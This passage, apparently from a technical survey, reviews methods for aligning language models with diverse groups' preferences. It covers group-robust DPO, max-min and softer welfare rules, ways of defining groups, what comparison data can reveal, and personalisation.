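where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and h is log(π/πref) for the answer that the annotator chose minus the same quantity for the one they rejected. Group-robust DPO looks for the policy with the smallest maximum of L_g over the groups.

The algorithm keeps a weight w_g for each group, and the weights sum to one. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, and note its group g and its loss.
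2. Multiply w_g by exp(η · loss · N/N_g) and rescale all the weights. Here η is a step size, N is the number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g.
3. Update the policy to reduce the loss on this comparison, with the step scaled by w_g · N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for the algorithm drawing small groups less often. Groups with persistently high losses gain weight, but the others keep some influence, whereas MaxMin-RLHF updates for only one group at a time. Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps the average error in the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the loss is convex, as it is when only the last layer of a language model is trained.

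Their language-model experiment used Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It applied the same weighting to IPO, a method related to DPO whose squared loss makes overconfident policies less likely. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than plain IPO for the worst-fitted country, and the gap between countries narrowed. The second and fifth groups gained weight. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had supplied more data than any other country, which would show that the worst-off group need not be a minority. The experiment gives little evidence about disagreement within a country because it always treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one.

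A group can also have a high loss because its choices are inconsistent, even when the model fits them perfectly. With a perfect fit, a group that chooses the same answer nine times in ten has a loss of 0.33, while a group that chooses it six times in ten has a loss of 0.67, close to the 0.69 of random guessing. The noisier group therefore looks worst off even when nothing more can be done for it. The consistent group's loss would have to double before that group looked worst off, and by then the model would give its preferred answer a probability of only about 51%. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would fix this, much as regret does for rewards, but it would require estimating that minimum.

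Simulations by Ramesh and colleagues show that a lower worst-case loss does not always mean better answers for the worst-served group. They measured both the worst-case loss and how far the model's chosen answer fell short, in true reward, of the best answer for that group. In their main simulations, the robust methods did better on both measures. In two further ones, robust IPO had a lower worst-case loss than plain IPO but a larger shortfall, which they attribute to overfitting. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size did almost as well as the robust methods.

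Group-robust DPO also changes the problem by adding the group's name to the prompt, as in "Opinion of people in Nigeria on…", so the model can answer each group differently. Ramesh and colleagues prove that giving each group its own best policy is then optimal for their worst-case objective. With enough data and a flexible enough model, no group has to compromise, so the robust weighting matters only because real models and datasets are limited. This approach, which is close to what Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism, works well when users are willing to say which group they belong to, but it does not help a developer who must give everyone the same answer.

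### Softer rules

Ramesh and colleagues concede that the max-min objective may be "overly conservative" and hurt average performance. They suggest minimising (1 − χ) times the average loss plus χ times the worst group's loss, with χ between 0 and 1. Applied to utilities, this rule selects the flatter policy in the four-group example when χ exceeds 0.47. It also provides more moderate insurance, guarding against a shift in only a fraction χ of the user mix. They leave the choice of χ to future work.

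Xiong and Singh use a weighted version of the α family, written with an exponent p = 1 − α, so max-min is the limit as p goes to minus infinity. Retraining a model for every value of p would take a lot of computation, so they define the set of reward combinations that reach a target level and move the policy's expected rewards towards that set. Each step requires only the best policy for a weighted average of the rewards, which they can get by multiplying together the best policies for the separate rewards, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the result. Once a developer has those separate policies, trying a different p takes almost no further training.

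The choice of zero point is also a problem for softer rules, and in one respect a worse one. Adding the same constant to every group's utility never changes which policy max-min selects, but it can change which policy a softer rule selects. In the four-group example, adding 1 to every utility makes the rule with α = 3 switch back to the unequal policy, by 1.68 to 1.57. A developer therefore has to fix the zero point, as well as α or p, to decide how much inequality matters.

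*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares different rules by experiment. In its method, each group scores the policy's answers with its own preference predictor, and a server combines the scores. The server gives more weight to groups whose scores have been low so far. A group whose running score is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server switches to a plain average. The scores measure how closely an answer matches the group's predicted opinions, and for every group a score of 1 means a perfect match, so the comparability problem is much smaller than with Bradley-Terry rewards.

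The table shows the results when models had to rank the options in survey questions. Each cell gives the average score across groups, then the score of the worst-served group.

| Survey and model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| International, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
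| International, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| United States, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| United States, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| United States, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Training on the minimum helped the worst-served group in all six cases, compared with training on the average. It lowered the average score in three, most of all for Llama on the international survey. Adaptive weights gave a higher average score than training on the minimum in all six cases, and a higher score for the worst-served group in four.

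In a second task, where models predicted how opinion was distributed over the options, training on the minimum sometimes gave the worst-served group a lower score than training on the average. With Llama on the US survey, that group scored 0.811 with the minimum and 0.824 with the average. A rule that defines the right goal can evidently still be a poor training signal, perhaps because it discards information in the other groups' scores. Adaptive weights did not always beat the minimum, however. With Qwen on the US survey, the average score was 0.780 with adaptive weights and 0.823 with the minimum.

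The experiments use small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the tables have no error bars, so differences of a point or less mean little. Srewa and colleagues also appear to take the minimum for each answer separately, whereas MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' average rewards. The results give a reason to try adaptive weights, but they don't directly test MaxMin-RLHF.

*PAFO* aims instead for a Pareto improvement over a baseline model, meaning that at least one group gains and no group loses. It merges its group-specific reward models into one, trained to reproduce their reward differences with the user's identity and history as input. On DSP, a dataset with five types of user, accuracy for minority users rose from 31.5% with a standard reward model to 74.5%, while accuracy for the majority went from 78.76% to 78.72%. Giving minority data more weight in training raised minority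 accuracy almost as much, to 72.7%, but lowered majority accuracy by 2.4 points. On the other dataset, both groups gained.

So much of the harm to minorities in reward modelling seems to be avoidable with almost no loss to anyone. But this works because the reward model receives information about who the user is and can score the same answer differently for different people. With a single policy that gives everyone the same answer, improvements that make no one worse off eventually run out, and the Pareto criterion can't decide between the policies that remain. In the four-group example, moving from either policy to the other makes someone worse off, so a developer who accepts only Pareto improvements would keep whichever policy came first.

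## Defining the groups, learning their preferences, or personalising instead

Max-min, regret and the softer rules all start from a list of groups, and the policy they select depends on how developers define those groups. They can ask people for demographic details such as age or country, or infer clusters from people's choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

### Labels, clusters and who counts as worst off

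Imagine a chatbot with four equally large kinds of user, whose expected rewards under the current policy are as follows.

| | Urban | Rural | Average by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Old | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Average by place | 0.70 | 0.45 | |

If the developer groups users by age, the young are worst off on average, and training can raise that average by doing even more for young people in cities, who already do best. If the developer groups them by place, rural users are the worst-off group, even though the older ones do fairly well. Only grouping by both age and place, which gives four groups, directs training at the young rural users.

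Under max-min, splitting a group can lower the minimum but never raise it, because at least one part must do no better than the whole. Splitting a group into two identical halves changes nothing, which is an advantage over rules that give every group equal weight. Wu and Bodhwani point out that under those rules, dividing one perspective in two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

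However, dividing people into finer groups leaves fewer respondents in each. Wu and Bodhwani warn that an estimate by age, gender and religion may rest on much less data than one by age and gender. This is a particular problem for max-min because it targets the group with the lowest estimated reward, which may be lowest only because of sampling error. If 20 groups all have a true reward of 0.5 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will average about 0.31, and training will target a group that is no worse served than the others. Partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, reduces this error but may also hide a group that really is different.

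Demographic groups judge answers differently. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives' scores were 27.9% higher than liberals', and Black participants' scores were 44% higher than White participants'. A group that scores every answer higher may still rank the answers in the same order, so these gaps alone don't show that the groups would prefer different answers. But models fine-tuned on different groups' preferences also behaved differently, which suggests that the groups differed in more than how they used the scale.

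Training that preserved disagreement reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes. None of these averages measures how much people disagree within a group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and audit a population, not to assume that each group has a standard viewpoint.

Clusters avoid that assumption, but fixing their number in advance can hide a minority. Suppose everyone answers two kinds of question equally often. On the first, 95% of users choose C over D nine times in ten, and the other 5% do so one time in ten. On the second, the 95% split into two equal camps, one choosing A over B 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, while the 5% have no preference. If the algorithm is limited to two clusters, separating the two large camps improves the fit about 50% more than isolating the 5%. The two clusters then absorb the minority,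 and no reward model represents it when max-min training begins.

The algorithm can also find groups that don't exist. If everyone is indifferent between A and B and picks one at random three times, sorting people by their more frequent choice produces one cluster that chose A 75% of the time and another that chose it 25% of the time. If they chose again, both clusters would choose A half the time.

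Wu and Bodhwani therefore caution that a cluster that predicts choices well need not correspond to a community or a stable set of values. They suggest testing whether the clusters survive resampling of the data, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they add anything to simple labels or a few earlier answers. Even clusters that pass may fit some people badly, because MaxMin-RLHF puts each person in exactly one, and someone may share one cluster's preferences about medical advice and another's about jokes.

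### Learning from a small minority

Even when the groups are defined correctly, a small one may supply too few comparisons to train a good reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review test with minority shares from 1% to 20%. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share fell, and approached parity with the majority only when that share was about 20%. The original test used a 20% minority, so it did not reveal the problem.

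The error in a fitted reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 100, so its reward model has about ten times the error of one fitted to all the data. Developers can recruit more people from a group with a demographic label, but this is harder for a cluster they discover only after collecting the data.

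Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, lets the groups learn from each other's comparisons. Group u's reward is

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features of the prompt and answer, B is a d × K matrix shared by all groups, and w_u is a list of K non-negative weights that sum to one. One can think of the columns of B as K basic tastes and of w_u as the group's mixture of them. Everyone's comparisons help to fit B, so ideally the minority's own data only has to determine its weights. The policy then trains on the max-min objective, with a deduction for uncertainty about the rewards.

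They compared the two methods on three tasks, each with two simulated groups whose membership they knew:

- **Film reviews (GPT-2).** The majority wanted brevity. The minority gave positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%.
- **School mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B).** Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The rest went to brevity for the majority and to Socratic explanation, which proceeds by guiding questions, for the minority.
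- **Dialogue (TinyLlama-1.1B).** The majority gave harmlessness a weight of 70% and helpfulness 30%. The minority cared only about helpfulness.

The table shows how often each method's answers scored higher with the minority than those of a max-min policy trained on the true rewards. Each cell gives the percentage for MaxMin-RLHF, then for SharedRep-RLHF.

| Minority share | Film reviews | Mathematics | Dialogue |
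|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4 / 25.3 | 19.9 / 29.7 | 33 / 34 |
| 5% | 25.2 / 26.0 | 4.9 / 25.3 | – |
| 10% | 28.3 / 31.8 | 11.4 / 28.9 | 30 / 32 |
| 15% | – | 30.5 / 24.9 | – |
| 20% | 24.0 / 31.5 | 31.7 / 22.8 | – |

The advertised gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-percentage-point difference in mathematics at a minority share of 5%. The difference is that large largely because MaxMin-RLHF scored only 4.9%, far below its score at a 1% share. Five times as much minority data should have helped, so luck in training probably contributed. At shares of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better by about 6 and 9 points. Sharing seems most useful when the minority is very small, and it may hurt a group that has enough data of its own.

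In the dialogue task, the majority was the worst-off group. With a 1% minority, Mukherjee and colleagues report that SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. The max-min objective is the lowest group score, so SharedRep-RLHF did worse here on the measure it was meant to improve.

It is also unclear why the method helps when it does. Lemma 2 of the AAAI version bounds the error of every group's reward model using the size of the whole dataset. This bound can't be right in general, because a group that supplied a single comparison would get the same guarantee as one that supplied thousands, even though its reward model's weights would be almost unknown.

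If K is at least the number of groups, B can hold a separate column for each group, and the best fit is the same as with separate reward models. All three tasks had two groups, and the reported results used K = 2 or K = 16. The gains therefore probably come from how training approaches the best fit, perhaps because early updates to the shared layer move both groups' rewards together. A test with more groups than columns would show whether the groups share tastes that the method can exploit.

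### What people's choices can reveal

To apply an egalitarian rule, a developer has to know how benefits are spread across people, and a larger dataset doesn't help if its comparisons lack this information. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey why one comparison from each person cannot provide it.

For example, everyone might be indifferent between answers A and B, or half might choose A 90% of the time and the other half B 90% of the time. If each person chooses once, both populations split 50:50. Either answer is fine for the first population, but in the second, either one leaves half the people with the answer they usually reject, so a third answer that everyone finds tolerable may be better.

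Asking each person two similar questions can distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one. Each person's two choices will match 50% of the time in the indifferent population and 82% of the time in the divided one (0.9² + 0.1²).

The 2026 version of *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram and colleagues) proves that one comparison per annotator is not enough when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, even if rewards are linear in known features. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for people who always choose the answer they prefer. It also shows that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in its model. A developer could then evaluate an answer under any welfare function, including max-min.

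Their model represents each person's preferences by a vector of length one, so it assumes that everyone cares equally overall. This helps explain why one comparison per person is enough to maximise average welfare in the model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, without such an assumption, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal even the average reward when users differ. The result on two comparisons therefore doesn't solve the problem of comparing one group's rewards with another's.

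Developers could also ask many people to rank three answers, which can reveal correlations between preferences, such as whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* (MIT News, 2026) reports a proof by MIT researchers that two-way comparisons alone cannot reveal these correlations.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) notes that apparent disagreement can come from lasting differences between people, from passing noise, or from a forced choice between answers that someone considers equal. A "no preference" button would help identify the forced choices. Repeated choices by the same annotator help separate lasting differences from noise, but only if the dataset has kept the annotators' identifiers.

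Even a long record of each annotator's choices is uninformative if the candidate answers are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the candidate replies are all secular, no comparison will reveal this difference, and a clustering algorithm will group both kinds of user together.

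Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They asked participants to choose among answers selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. However, the English answers of 21 language models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

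Asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%. Standard training methods learned the different values much better from these answers than from answers sampled separately from all 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which each annotator took part in many conversations. The dataset suits methods like MaxMin-RLHF better than most preference data does, because it has both varied answers and repeated choices by the same people.

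### Would fairness cost too much?

The main extra computation in max-min training is scoring answers with every group's reward model, which is modest when there are few groups. If the reward models share one language model and differ only in a small final layer, most of that computation is needed only once per answer.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. They argue that RLHF faces an "alignment trilemma", in which no system can at once represent diverse values, stay robust to attacks and changes in its users, and be trained with a feasible amount of computation and data. They state that achieving the first two for a global population requires operations that grow exponentially in number with the complexity of the context, and that true global representation needs 10 to 100 million samples.

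The paper doesn't prove this, although its abstract announces a proof. The main result is an "informal" statement with no derivation, and the limitations section describes the complexity arguments as sketches.

Its definition of representativeness also does little to protect minorities. A policy counts as representative if the developer's estimate of its average value to the population is accurate to within ε, so even a policy that is useless to a minority can qualify.

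Estimating an average also doesn't get harder as the population grows. If people could report utilities between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,400 would be enough to estimate one policy's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population was a million or a billion. Estimating the averages of a million policies at once would take about 88,000 people. In practice, people give comparisons instead of utilities, and annotators are rarely a random sample. Those are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't imply that the work required grows exponentially. The trilemma may still be a useful reminder that these goals can conflict, but it sets no limit on what max-min training can achieve.

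### Personalisation

Developers could instead give each user a different answer. Training a separate reward model for every user would take far more data than most users supply, so personalisation methods usually describe each user with a few numbers. PAL, a 2025 method by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, learns a small set of prototypes, or typical patterns of preference, from everyone's comparisons and represents each user as a mixture of them. SharedRep-RLHF applies a similar idea to groups rather than individuals.

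A user can be modelled as a mix of prototypes instead of belonging wholly to one cluster. If one prototype scores brief answers two reward points above detailed ones, and another scores them two points below, a user with weights of 75% and 25% favours brief answers by one point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that user will choose the brief answer 73% of the time. Because the two weights sum to one, the system has to learn only one number about a new user, and a few choices may give a reasonable estimate.

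Personalisation also avoids the hardest choices in max-min training. The ten-year-old and the specialist can each get an explanation that suits them, so the developer doesn't have to decide whose loss matters more or put their rewards on the same scale. Group-robust DPO partly personalises responses by adding the group's name to the prompt.

But some people may still be served poorly. Because the prototypes come from pooled data, a rare taste may not get its own prototype, just as the 5% minority disappeared when the algorithm looked for only two clusters. New users also need a default answer until the system has learned something about them. If people with unusual tastes give up early because the default suits them badly, the system never learns what they wanted. Choosing that default again means choosing one policy for everyone, and max-min is one way to do it.

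Some outputs have to be the same for everyone, such as a public notice, a summary of a meeting, or the rules on which requests a model refuses. An answer can also affect people who aren't using the chatbot, and a reward model of the user's tastes gives those people's interests no weight unless the user cares about them. Personalisation can't settle these conflicts, so a developer still has to choose a welfare function.

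A closer fit to each user is not always better. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting individual preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in the wider population. For example, a user who asks what other people think about car-free streets needs to hear views that a model of that user's own preferences might rank last.
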